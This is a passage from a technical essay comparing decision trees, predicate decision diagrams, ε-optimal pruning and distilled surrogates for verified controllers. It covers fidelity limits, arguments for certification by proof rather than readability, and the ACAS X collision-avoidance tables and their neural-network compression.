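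The comparison with BDDs is convincing, though most of the gain comes from using predicates at all, since ordinary trees are already 73% smaller than the BDDs. The comparison with trees is much weaker, because for a typical controller in this set, a PDD is about as large as a tree. The PDD is smaller in eight cases, the same size in eight and larger in nine. The average saving is 16%, but it falls to about 4% without the ten-room building and practically disappears if we also leave out a traffic controller.

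The following table gives the number of tests at each stage for six of the controllers.

| Controller | States | Bit-level BDD | Tree | PDD, first version | After reordering | After removing contradictions | Final PDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dcdc | 593,089 | 814 | 135 | 149 | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| 10rooms | 26,244 | 1,102 | 8,648 | 1,332 | 419 | 344 | 344 |
| traffic_30m | 16,639,662 | 4,522 | 6,286 | 11,088 | 5,461 | 2,497 | 2,350 |
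| cdrive.10 | 1,921 | 6,151 | 1,200 | 9,442 | 3,828 | 3,828 | 1,200 |
| exploding-blocksworld.5 | 76,741 | 39,436 | 2,490 | 14,857 | 6,648 | 6,504 | 3,635 |
| pnueli-zuck.5 | 303,427 | 59,217 | 85,685 | 1,304,402 | 496,033 | 73,139 | 72,192 |

The controller dcdc, for a voltage converter, has 593,089 states, and its PDD has 135 tests. This large reduction comes entirely from the tree, and no part of the diagram is shared. Sharing does help for the ten-room building, where the PDD has 344 tests and the tree has 8,648. In that PDD, 211 tests have more than one incoming arrow.

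The fixed order increases the diagram's size considerably in most other cases. For cdrive.10, the first version of the PDD is almost eight times as large as the tree, and the later steps only reduce it to about the tree's size. The diagram for exploding-blocksworld.5 is still 46% larger than the tree after those steps.

The clearest failure is pnueli-zuck.5, a controller for a protocol that shares a resource between processes. Its PDD still has 72,192 tests, fewer than the tree but more than the bit-level BDD. Building the PDD took about nine hours, and reordering it took another two and a half. The tree uses only 78 distinct predicates, but repeated predicates alone do not make a diagram small, because whole groups of tests must also lead to the same actions in the same way. More expressive tests do not solve the problem either. The best tree Jüngermann and colleagues found for this controller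 has about 41,600 tests, many of them quadratic.

The exact trees may be large partly because Storm exported only one action for each state, even where others might have been just as good, and the trees have to reproduce every one of those choices. Ashok and colleagues suspect that permissive tables, which allow several actions per state, would lead to smaller trees, and Kinská and colleagues now start from such tables.

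Chakraborty and colleagues argue that PDDs become more efficient as systems grow. They built diagrams for a protocol with 3 to 17 processes, and the share of nodes with several incoming arrows rose from zero to more than 80%. The diagrams also get smaller relative to the table, with about half as many nodes as states for ten processes and about a quarter as many for 17. But the diagram for 17 processes still has 34,572 nodes for 131,071 states. For the largest systems tested, each additional process makes the diagram about 84% larger, so the relative saving helps with storage more than with reading.

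Sharing may also make it harder to see when a test applies. In a tree, only one path leads to each test, so the answers along that path describe exactly the states that reach it. In a diagram, several paths can lead to a shared test, and a reader has to trace all of them. The comparison with avoiding duplicate code seems right if the shared part has a purpose that a person could name, but less persuasive if two parts are identical only by coincidence.

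For the heating controller of the ten-room building, the choice of representation makes an enormous difference:

| Representation | Keeps all allowed actions? | Tests | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Yes | 8,648 | One variable and a constant |
| Bit-level BDD | Yes | 1,102 | Single bits |
| PDD | Yes | 344 | One variable and a constant |
| Tree with weighted sums | Yes | 53 | Several variables at once |
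| Tree with quadratic tests | Yes | 24 | Up to 35 terms |
| Tree with one action per state | No | 3 | One variable and a constant |

Only the last of these is easy to read, but it is also the only one that discards allowed actions. Giving up those actions for readability makes sense if the building just has to stay within a temperature range, but it would be a bad choice for an emergency braking system that should leave a human driver as much freedom as possible.

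### What an exact representation preserves

An exact tree or diagram allows the same actions as the table in every state the table lists, so any proof about the table also holds for the tree. If the program has kept only one action per state, the safety guarantee still carries over. The tree also inherits every mistake in the model and the specification.

When a state is missing from the table, a lookup finds nothing and can raise an alarm, but a tree still returns an action. Suppose the model of the braking car implied that gap 2 at high speed never occurs, so the table had no row for it. The single test "gap at most 1" would then reproduce the remaining seven rows exactly. If the model is wrong and the car gets into this state, it holds and may crash. The fourth step in building a PDD can also change the original tree's action in such a state. At least in safety-critical systems, it would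 be sensible to check separately whether the table covers the current state.

Exactness also limits how small a representation can get. Jüngermann and colleagues point out that a tree needs at least one leaf for every distinct set of allowed actions, and that a tree with *n* leaves has *n* − 1 tests. The permissive helicopter controller has 238 such sets, so any exact tree for it has at least 237 tests and 475 nodes, whatever predicates it uses. A decision diagram can merge nodes, but it still needs at least 237 tests to reach 238 different leaves, because each test has two outgoing arrows and every node except the top one needs at least one incoming arrow.

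The smallest of the 25 final PDDs has 12 tests. Eight have fewer than 60, few enough that an engineer could probably study one diagram in an afternoon, but seven have more than 1,000.

Dividing a large exact representation can make it more manageable. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) does this for shields, which block actions judged too risky before a learned controller can take them. A shield must also be permissive, leaving the controller every action that is safe enough. For a car on a three-lane highway, the shield is a table with 232,216 entries. As a single tree with predicates such as the distance to the nearest car, it has 555 nodes.

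Rieder and colleagues instead build a first tree with 57 nodes that sorts the states into four groups. In safe states every action has an acceptable risk, in critical states only some do, and in dangerous states none do, although the car has not yet violated the safety requirement. In unsafe states the car has already violated it. A second tree, with about 45 nodes on average, shows which actions the shield allows for the states in one leaf of the first tree. A reader can understand a particular situation from these two trees, about 100 nodes in total, but checking the entire shield still requires reading a second tree for every critical or dangerous leaf.

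## Smaller trees at a measured loss, and readable substitutes for neural networks

An exact tree reproduces every decision in the table, even for states the system almost never enters. Engineers who accept a slightly suboptimal controller can leave out many of these decisions. In July 2026, Kinská and colleagues presented dtControl 2+ε, a program that builds these smaller trees for Markov decision processes and calculates how much performance each one loses.

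### ε-optimal trees

The value of a controller is the number the specification asks about, such as the probability of reaching a goal without a crash. A controller π is ε-optimal if

|V^π(s₀) − V(s₀)| ≤ ε,

where *s₀* is the initial state, *V^π(s₀)* is the value of π from there, and *V(s₀)* is the best value that any controller can achieve. If the best controller reaches the goal with probability 0.95 and ε is 0.01, every controller that reaches it with probability 0.94 or more qualifies. With ε = 0 the controller has to be optimal, but it may still choose different actions from the table.

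The program has Storm solve the model, then collects several optimal actions per state where possible. To keep a robot from waiting forever, it allows an optimal action only if that action has some chance of bringing the goal closer. It then drops the states in which the decision makes no difference or too little to matter.

| Why the program drops a state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| It allows every available action there | The car can do nothing but brake |
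| The best and the worst controller differ by less than ε from there on, or not at all | A collision is already unavoidable |
| Every choice leads to the same later state | Two lanes merge before anything else happens |
| The allowed actions never lead there from the initial state | A car that starts far behind never gets to gap 1 |

Very little remains after this step. On average, the program builds the tree from fewer than 1% of the model's states.

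It then builds the tree much as dtControl 2.0 does, with three changes. It can take tests directly from the conditions in the model's source code, so no expert has to write them. When it compares tests, it can give more weight to states that come up often or where a wrong action would greatly worsen the result. It can also stop splitting when nearly all the remaining states agree on an action. If the finished tree has fewer than 50 nodes, the program also prunes it. It tries replacing each test whose branches both end in leaves with a single leaf, and has Storm calculate the value of each resulting tree. It keeps the replacement that loses the least value and repeats the process until any further replacement would push the loss above ε.

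Stopping early can cause too large a loss, because a few states may matter a great deal. Storm therefore checks the tree before the program returns it. If the loss is greater than ε, the program builds a new tree with a stricter stopping rule, and after at most six attempts it no longer stops early. A 2015 method learned mainly from the states that came up often in simulations. When Kinská and colleagues rebuilt it, some of its trees lost more than ε.

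### A robot on a hillside

In one example, a robot on a grid has to reach a place that needs repairs without hitting an obstacle. It can move in four directions, but the grid lies on a hillside, so at every step it has a 10% chance of sliding south instead. The exact tree for the optimal controller has 33 nodes. The tree needs no decisions for the column x = 0, because the controller never enters it. Removing these decisions and making similar reductions shrinks the tree to 21 nodes with no loss.

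At ε = 0.001, only five nodes remain, two tests and three leaves. The robot goes up to the top border, then right to the edge, then down. This route is easy to remember, but it contains a mistake. The robot climbs in places where it should move right, so it can slide back down, possibly several times, and hit an obstacle. Its probability of success is at most 0.001 below the optimum, but the loss consists of crashes, and at least some of the 16 removed nodes had prevented them.

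### Rare states

The main objection to ε-optimality in safety-critical systems is that the margin applies to an average over everything that can happen from the initial state. A terrible decision barely changes that average if the system rarely has to make it, yet these are the decisions certifiers care about.

In the earlier braking car example, holding at gap 2 and high speed shrinks the gap to 1 with probability 0.3 and causes a collision with probability 0.1. A tree with the single test "gap at most 1" keeps holding in this state until the gap shrinks or the car collides. Even if the car always brakes in time at gap 1, it collides with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. If the car enters this state once in every 250 trips, the tree adds 0.25/250 = 0.001 to the collision probability per trip. If the best controller never collides, the tree passes at ε = 0.001 despite a 25% chance of collision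 each time the car enters this state.

The margin is also absolute, so if the best controller collides on one trip in 10,000, ε = 0.01 permits a collision probability of 0.0101, about a hundred times as high. When the task is to maximise a probability and the best controller achieves less than ε, pruning returns a trivial tree, because every controller is within ε of the best.

Part of the objection can be answered because Storm calculates the tree's own value. A certifier with a numerical limit, say one collision in 100,000 trips, can compare that value with the limit directly and ignore ε. A tree that meets the limit in the model is as acceptable in this respect as a table that does.

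But the calculation relies on the probabilities in the model, so an ε-optimal tree depends more heavily on the model than an exact tree does. If the car gets into the dangerous state on one trip in 25 instead of one in 250, the ε-optimal tree causes ten times as many collisions, whereas an exact tree for the worst-case controller still brakes there. Setting ε to 0 doesn't entirely solve this, because the program still drops states that are unreachable in the model.

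A sensible compromise would be to keep safety exact and accept losses only in comfort or fuel use. Engineers could first compute the permissive controller for the safety specification, then look for a small tree that chooses among the actions it allows. The list of safe actions would still have to be stored, and it could be as long as the original table. A certifier could read the small tree to see how the car drives, but would need the list to see why it is safe.

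### Searching for the best tree of a given size

A program can also fix the tree's size and look for the best tree of that size, instead of fixing the loss and looking for a small tree. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a slippery maze. The optimal controller needs 12.8 steps on average to reach the exit, and the smallest tree for it has depth 4, meaning up to four tests in a row. The best tree of depth 2 needs 13.3 steps. It avoids a staircase-shaped corner of the maze and makes poor decisions inside it. A program that only rewrites the optimal controller cannot find this tree, because the tree represents a different controller.

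Such searches take a lot of computation because the number of possible trees grows very quickly with depth. With 50 possible tests and four actions, a full tree of depth 3 has seven tests and eight leaves, so there are 50⁷ · 4⁸ ≈ 5 · 10¹⁶ candidates. At depth 4 there are about 10³⁵. These searches are NP-hard, as is the search for the smallest exact tree.

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, turned the whole search into one optimisation problem, which they call OMDT. Its central quantity, *x(s,a)*, measures how often the controller takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits counting slightly less. OMDT maximises the total reward

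Σ x(s,a) · r(s,a),

where *r(s,a)* is the expected reward for that action, under the condition that the system leaves each state as often as it enters it:

Σ_a x(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ · Σ_{s′,a} P(s | s′,a) · x(s′,a).

Here *p₀(s)* is the probability of starting in *s*, *P* gives the probability of moving from *s′* to *s*, and γ, just below 1, discounts later visits. Standard software solves the problem quickly up to this point. OMDT then adds yes-or-no variables for the test at each node, the action at each leaf and the direction each state takes at each node. Solving time can grow exponentially with the size of this formulation. For tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, with just 2,424 states and seven tests, the formulation has 61,239 variables and 218,175 constraints.

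With trees limited to seven tests, Vos and Verwer's method, OMDT, came close to the optimum on eight of 13 small problems. For seven problems, it also proved within two hours that no better tree of this size exists. On tic-tac-toe, it reached only 0.43 on a scale where random play scores 0 and optimal play scores 1.

Andriushchenko and colleagues' program, dtPaynt, breaks the search for the best tree into smaller problems. It takes a large set of candidate trees and calculates the best controller that uses only actions some tree in the set could choose. If even this controller is no better than the best tree so far, the program discards the set. Otherwise, it checks whether a tree in the set represents the controller. If one does, the program keeps it as the new best tree. If not, it splits the set in two and repeats these steps on each half.

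This approach works better on larger models. In tests with 21 models and tree depths up to 8, dtPaynt and OMDT were about equal on the small models, and OMDT never did better on the large ones. For a consensus protocol, dtPaynt found a ten-test tree that scores over 0.93, while the exact tree is 38 times larger. But both programs usually reached the 20-minute limit, and they could not solve problems that need deep trees. In one maze, dtPaynt's best tree scored 0.76.

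*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) alternates between two steps. It calculates how good each state is under the current tree, then searches for the tree that makes the best next decisions given these values. This search branches only over the parts of the tree, not over every state. Each search is guaranteed to find the best tree for the current values, but the final tree is guaranteed to be the best only if some tree of the chosen size is optimal for the whole problem, and small trees often are not.

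The experiments gave mixed results. With an hour per problem and trees of depth 3, SPOT found better trees than OMDT on five of nine problems and worse ones on four. When SPOT started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it did better on five problems, tied on one and did worse on three. The largest improvement was from 0.05 to 0.64, on a version of FireWire. A reported gain of 506% on a network protocol was a rise from 0.0005 to 0.0029, where 1 is optimal, so both trees are practically useless.

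Applying a computationally intensive search to small parts of a tree seems more promising. Andriushchenko and colleagues took an exact tree with 236 tests for a network model with 1.5 million states and used dtPaynt to replace one subtree after another. After half an hour, the tree had 22 tests, with a loss of less than 1%. *Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs* (Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea into a separate program, dtNESt, which alternates between learning trees and shrinking them.

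### Good explanations or easy benchmarks?

Kinská and colleagues compared dtControl 2+ε with dtControl 2, dtNESt and dtPaynt on 38 benchmarks, most of them from a standard collection for verification tools. dtControl 2+ε produced smaller trees than dtControl 2 on every benchmark, and they were more than a hundred times smaller on 12. Its trees were at least as small as dtNESt's on every benchmark that both programs finished, and more than ten times smaller on ten. dtPaynt solved only 15 benchmarks, and its trees were larger than dtControl 2+ε's on nine of them.

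The comparison somewhat favours the new program. Its result for each benchmark is the smallest tree from 12 settings. At ε = 0.01, it is also compared with programs whose controllers had to be optimal, because dtControl 2 cannot use a margin and dtNESt mostly failed with internal errors when given one. But the new program's trees are already much smaller than dtControl 2's at ε = 0, so the margin explains only part of the improvement.

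The number of trees with at most 15 nodes rises from 15 at ε = 0 to 28 at ε = 10⁻⁶ and 30 at ε = 0.01. Ten benchmarks produced no tree at ε = 0 because of numerical problems, which may account for much of the first increase. We therefore cannot conclude that allowing a loss of one in a million nearly doubles the number of readable controllers.

At ε = 0.01, 18 of the 38 trees have a single node. A controller with such a tree takes the same action wherever it is available and picks at random elsewhere.

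| Benchmark | dtControl 2 | dtNESt | dtControl 2+ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pnueli-Zuck protocol, five processes | 171,373 nodes | no result | 1 node |
| Israeli-Jalfon protocol, ten processes | 1,317 nodes | 719 nodes | 1 node |
| Two stations sharing a network, shortest time | 125 nodes | 25 nodes | 5 nodes at ε = 10⁻⁶, 3 at ε = 0.01 |

The first of these is the protocol for which Chakraborty and colleagues' diagram still had 72,192 tests. The task is to find the highest probability that the first process reaches a certain point. That probability is 1 if the process takes one particular step whenever it can and everything else happens at random. The large exact tree recorded arbitrary choices among equally good actions.

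In the Israeli-Jalfon protocol, processes pass tokens around until only one is left, which happens with probability 1 whatever the controller does. According to the data of Kinská and colleagues, the same is true of four of the 38 benchmarks, in which no decision in any state affects the result. A single node correctly describes such a controller, but the controller makes no consequential decisions that need explaining.

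Andriushchenko and colleagues had already found optimal trees without any tests for larger or similar versions of both protocols, although Kinská and colleagues describe the single-node solutions as previously unobserved. Andriushchenko and colleagues also noted that random choices suffice in several other problems from the same collection. They explain that small trees can work when the optimal controller visits few states, when many states offer only one action, or when a random choice is good enough.

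Most of the single-node trees are therefore better evidence about the benchmarks than about how well people can understand difficult controllers. A developer can still learn from them that the specification hardly constrains the system, and may decide to write a stricter one. Node counts also slightly understate how much a reader needs to know, because predicting what a single-node controller will do requires knowing which actions are available in each state, and the tree does not contain this information. Some systems cannot choose actions at random, so their engineers would have to switch random choice off.

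The tree for the two stations is a better example of an explanation. If the first station is starting or transmitting, the controller lets it finish, or triggers collision detection if there has been a collision. Otherwise, the second station gets its turn. The tree describes this decision in five nodes, down from 125. One version of the consensus protocol, however, still needs 435 nodes at ε = 0.01. Eight of the 38 benchmarks stay above 15 nodes even with this generous margin, and they are the better test of whether the method can handle complicated behaviour.

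### Trees and programs in place of neural networks

OMDT, SPOT and dtPaynt all need a complete model, which engineers who use reinforcement learning often lack. The method in *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) only requires running the system, and it finds the tree that reaches the goal in the fewest steps. It works only if the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and it too has to search an exponentially large space of trees.

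Distillation takes much less computation. A program lets a trained network control a simulated system, records what it does in each state, and trains a tree to imitate it. But the tree makes mistakes, which lead to states missing from the recorded data. VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018, therefore lets the tree control the system too, looks up what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches, adds these examples to the data and trains a new tree. It also gives more weight to states where, by the network's own estimates, a wrong action would greatly reduce future rewards.

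Vos and Verwer found a weakness in this approach when the tree has to be small. They gave VIPER an optimal controller to imitate and allowed seven tests. On a problem where an agent has to cross a frozen lake of 12 by 12 squares without falling into a hole, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and OMDT's 0.68. The optimal controller often crosses the right-hand side of the lake, so VIPER used some of its tests to imitate it there, although its own tree never gets that far, and then had too few to avoid the holes on the left. More training would not help, because the optimal controller is too complicated for a tree of this size. VIPER did better than OMDT on tic-tac-toe, with 0.80 against 0.43, because it doesn't have to search through all the trees.

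Engineers can also start with a large tree and cut it down. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes a method that turns a network into a tree and then prunes it, measuring the reward after every step. Engineers can see how much reward each simplification loses and stop when the loss becomes too large. This resembles the pruning in dtControl 2+ε, but without a model the reward has to be measured in trial runs, which can easily miss a rare disaster.

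Distilled trees are often large. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), several agents move around and exchange messages, and each network gets its own tree, trained on 100,000 examples from 1,000 runs. A tree has about 1,800 tests with a maximum depth of 15, and about 4,200 with a depth of 20. Software can check trees of this size, but nobody will read 1,800 tests for every agent. The study treats the most common tests, such as the distance to the nearest target, as an audit trail for the controller's behaviour. Knowing that 18% of the tests concern the nearest target helps a little, but it isn't enough to predict what the agent will do.

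A controller can also be a short program, which suits actions that vary continuously. A program can set the braking force with a formula such as 0.4 · (desired gap − gap) + 0.7 · (own speed − speed of the car ahead), whereas a tree whose leaves name fixed actions can only approximate it in steps. Abhinav Verma and colleagues introduced this approach to reinforcement learning in 2018. As Xiong and colleagues explain, their method first trains a network, then searches for a program that imitates the network's decisions, in a language people designed for the purpose. The result depends on whether this language contains the right building blocks. Later work has moved closer to trees. In 2024, Hector Kohler and colleagues distilled networks into programs of nested tests that people can edit, and the 2026 pruning method uses their procedure for its first step.

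### Using the tree or only showing it

Engineers can install a distilled tree in place of the network. They can also keep the network in control, perhaps because it performs better, and use the tree to explain the network's behavior. In that case the tree is a surrogate, a form of post-hoc explanation, and this use requires very different evidence from replacing the network.

If the tree controls the car, it doesn't need to imitate the network closely. Engineers can discard the network and judge the tree by its own performance, and any proof about the tree applies to the system on the road. A tree that disagrees with the network may even perform better, as in the frozen lake example.

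If the network controls the car, the explanation is only as good as the tree's fidelity:

fidelity = (test states in which tree and network choose the same action) / (all test states).

In the multi-agent study, the test set has 20,000 examples held out from training. Suppose a tree matches the network on 99% of such a test set, and the network makes ten decisions per second. The tree then disagrees with the network once every ten seconds on average. These disagreements could all fall in emergencies, which are rare in most test data. Even if someone proves that the tree never lets the gap reach 0, the network may still let it reach 0 in any state where the two differ.

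If the tree and the network agree in all 20,000 test states, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that they disagree in fewer than about 3/20,000 = 0.015% of cases. At ten decisions per second, this could still mean about five disagreements per hour. The calculation also assumes that the test states are independent and typical of real driving, but successive moments of the same trip are not independent and not very varied.

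A certifier therefore cannot accept a surrogate with less than 100% fidelity in place of evidence about the network itself. Developers can still use the surrogate to decide what to check. If the tree suggests that the car's action does not depend on its speed at gap 2, they can test the network at that gap. But a manufacturer that wants credit for a readable controller should install the tree and accept any loss in performance.

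### Controllers that read camera images

All these methods assume that the controller's inputs mean something. The agents in the multi-agent study receive 50 numbers, including the distances to the nearest target and to the boundary. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers, and a tree would have to use tests such as whether the red value of a particular pixel is at most 97. The result changes with the light or when the car ahead moves slightly to the left. Even a tree with only three such tests would not meet the criterion that people can relate its decisions to real states.

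One solution is to split the controller in two. A network estimates the gap and the speed from the image, and a small tree chooses the action from these estimates. People can then read the decision rule, and after an accident, investigators can find out whether the estimate or the rule was at fault. But engineers have to decide in advance which quantities matter. If they leave out brake lights, the tree cannot react to them, even when they are clearly visible in the image.

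The first network remains unreadable, and the proof about the tree now applies only to the estimated state. If the speed is high and the network estimates a gap of 3 when the true gap is 2, the tree correctly chooses "hold" for the state it received, but the car may crash. Engineers can make the tree more cautious, for example by subtracting 1 from every estimated gap, but to justify this margin they have to know how wrong the estimates can be, which they can't learn from reading the tree.

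## The case for relying on proof and testing instead

Engineers can only find out how wrong a camera's estimates are by measuring them. Some philosophers and engineers would similarly approve a controller on evidence of what it does, without requiring the certifier to understand the rule by which it decides. Aviation authorities have already accepted ACAS X on roughly these terms. The system, which tells pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision, looks up its decisions in numeric tables with millions of entries.

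### Reliability without understanding

Alex John London makes this argument about medicine in "Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions" (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of why it works. London adds that medical theories are often wrong, so a good trial should count for more than a persuasive mechanism. For example, doctors used to give certain drugs to patients after heart attacks because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. In a placebo-controlled trial in the late 1980s, more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo. An engineer who trusts a decision tree because it looks sensible could be making the same mistake.

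In "Against Interpretability" (2020), Maya Krishnan asks what people want interpretability for. They may want to justify trusting a system, detect discrimination, or settle a disagreement between the system and a person. Krishnan argues that other means, such as a record of reliable results or an audit of the training data, often serve these purposes just as well. A certifier who wants to know that the braking car's gap never reaches 0 can have a program check every state, which is more dependable than reading the controller.

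In "A Misdirected Principle with a Catch" (2019), Scott Robbins objects to the principle that AI should be explicable. Robbins thinks the need for an explanation depends on the decision, whoever or whatever makes it. A refused loan calls for reasons, but many other decisions do not. Robbins also argues that people can judge a system's reasons only if they already know which reasons are acceptable, in which case they could write those reasons down as ordinary rules instead of using machine learning.

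Robbins's last step is arguably too quick, because people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. The engineers who read the three-node cruise controller did this. Krishnan's argument has a similar gap, because an audit can replace reading only if the auditor knows what to look for. Reading one pneumonia model revealed that it treated asthma as a sign of low risk, which nobody had thought to check. Kate Vredenburgh, in "The Right to Explanation" (2022), adds that people need explanations to contest decisions about themselves, though this matters more to a loan applicant than to a certifier.

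London's comparison with drugs has a different weakness. A trial with a few thousand patients can show whether a drug saves lives because deaths are fairly common among them, but mid-air collisions are so rare that no trial of a practical size would show whether a new system prevents them. The argument from reliability is therefore most convincing where people can define the outcome that matters and observe it often enough. The developers of ACAS X could define the outcome but couldn't observe it often enough, so they had to rely heavily on simulation.

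### A controller stored as a table

The older system, TCAS, uses rules that engineers wrote by hand. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes its general steps as straightforward but its details as very complex, with many special rules for sensor noise and pilot behaviour. These rules could be inspected, yet they still contained a serious weakness. Over Überlingen in 2002, TCAS issued a climb advisory to one aircraft and a descend advisory to the other, but the pilot advised to climb followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The rules did not allow TCAS to reverse the other aircraft's advisory, and the two collided.

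For ACAS X, the developers wrote down a Markov decision process and had a computer work out the advisories. The states, as many as 10 million, describe the positions and velocities of the aircraft. The actions are the possible advisories, such as "climb", and the option of staying silent. A near mid-air collision has a very high cost, an advisory has a small one, and reversing an advisory costs extra. The computer starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards, calculating for each state *s* and action *a*

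Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s,a) · min_{a′} Q(s′,a′),

where *c* is the immediate cost and *P* the probability of each next state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a near collision costs 1,000 and an advisory costs 1. If climbing leaves a 1% risk and silence a 5% risk, climbing costs 1 + 10 = 11 and silence costs 50, so the system tells the pilot to climb. If the risks are 0.05% and 0.1%, climbing costs 1.5 and silence costs 1, so it stays silent.

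This calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 MB. In flight, the system estimates the probabilities of the possible current states once per second and uses them to look up the best action. Kochenderfer and colleagues say the table is an advantage for approval because it "can be standardized, certified, and given to manufacturers of the system". Engineers update the logic by generating a new table, without changing the program code.

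Nobody reads millions of entries, but the developers charted parts of the logic. One chart, for a much simplified model, showed that the system sometimes delays its alert when the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude, because it is better to wait and see which aircraft ends up higher. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The chart also showed no alerts in the last five seconds before a collision, because the simplified model assumed that pilots take exactly five seconds to react, so a late alert seemed useless. The real model allows for a range of delays. People still learned something from looking at the controller, although they didn't need to follow every decision.

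### What the tests found and what the authorities approved

The developers tested ACAS X on four kinds of encounters. They replayed more than 100,000 real encounters recorded by radar, generated others from a statistical model of US airspace, simulated particular procedures such as approaches to parallel runways, and added very unlikely encounters that are hard to resolve. They tested and adjusted the system over six rounds. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that TCAS reduces the risk of a near mid-air collision to 9.0% of what it would be without a system, and ACAS X reduces it to 4.8%. ACAS X also issued 40% fewer alerts overall than TCAS.

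The tests also exposed a fault. On approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, ACAS X issued 10,363 advisories, compared with 7,580 from TCAS. The developers traced this to their model, which did not include such approaches. A reader of the table would have been unlikely to notice the omission. The tests revealed it because their scenarios did not come from the model that had produced the table.

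Formal analysis found other problems. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou, in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, studied how well methods for verifying probabilistic systems apply to ACAS X. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to determine the positions in which each advisory is safe, given precise assumptions about how the aircraft move. They compared the result with the version of ACAS X then under development and found cases where its advice conflicted with their theorem. They needed a readable statement of what counts as safe to make this comparison, but the controller itself did not have to be readable.

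According to Aerospace America, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began flight tests of ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, after the software had gone through millions of simulated encounters and 180,000 recorded ones.

The standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published a joint standard for ACAS Xa in 2018. The FAA's order setting minimum requirements for the equipment took effect in February 2020, and the International Civil Aviation Organization later accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) did the same in the EU for large turbine-powered aeroplanes. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023) had limited the proposal to ACAS Xa because it was the only version whose validation for European airspace had been considered.

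A standard can be approved before any equipment built to it is in use. Bianco, in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, writes that ACAS X has flown on commercial aircraft for years. But Maggard, reporting for the FAA in *Collision Avoidance Systems* (September 2023), wrote that nobody had yet applied for certification under the agency's order. ACAS X is therefore safer to cite as a precedent for approval than as a system with a long service record.

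Support for ACAS X has grown since an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025. FlightGlobal reports a simulation in which a prototype of the helicopter version would have warned the Army crew 73 seconds before the accident. In 2026, the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, recommended ACAS X for every aircraft now required to carry TCAS. It also asked for more informative alerts and a study of whether they could work at lower altitudes. The NTSB did not ask for a readable version of the logic in any of its recommendations on ACAS X.

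This precedent is limited, however. The authorities accepted a fixed table, and engineers can inspect the model and cost function that produced it, whereas a neural network trained on examples gives them less to inspect. Unlike a controller that drives a car alone, ACAS X also advises a pilot who remains responsible for the aircraft, and it acts only after air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. Maggard explains that the FAA tolerates a higher probability of failure than it usually would for failures this serious because pilots and air traffic controllers provide additional protection.

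### Compressing the tables into neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also recommend turns, and its tables are much larger. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) studies five tables for horizontal manoeuvres, one for each previous advisory. Each covers nearly 90 million states and takes up 944 MB. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

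In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues proposed replacing the original table with neural networks. The best-known version has 45 small networks, which together need about 3 MB. Each has six layers of 50 units and 13,305 parameters. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) found that neural networks performed as well as the table in simulation.

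But a network only approximates the table, so researchers wanted proofs about the networks. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that checks whether a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a given range. Each unit in these networks either passes on a positive value or outputs zero. Once we know which units do which, the network is a linear formula that standard methods can check. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by treating a unit's two cases separately only when the proof depends on it.

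Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, several of them on only one of the 45 networks. One property requires the system to advise a strong right turn if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Another requires it to repeat the last advisory or report no conflict if that advisory was a weak left turn and the vertical separation is large. Reluplex proved the first property for the network they tested and found a counterexample to the second.

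Nine years later, Boniol and colleagues checked the same properties on the original tables. They converted each table into an exact binary decision diagram so that a program could search for states that violate a property. The second property held, so the compression had introduced the network's violation. The first property failed on two of the five tables, and four of the ten properties failed on at least one. Either the tables are wrong in those states or the properties misdescribe what the system should do, and a proof cannot show which.

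The diagrams support the case for proof without readability. Each takes up only 1.8 to 2.8 MB, but omits the scores the system needs when several aircraft are nearby. The largest has 483,638 nodes, and the program code for all five is about 1.5 million lines long. No one could read that much code, but a computer can check a property for all 90 million states and return an exact counterexample if the property fails.

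Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of the states where no manoeuvre is needed, but in only 57% to 70% of those where one is. Some of the disagreement may reflect differences between versions of the tables, since the networks came from an early prototype.

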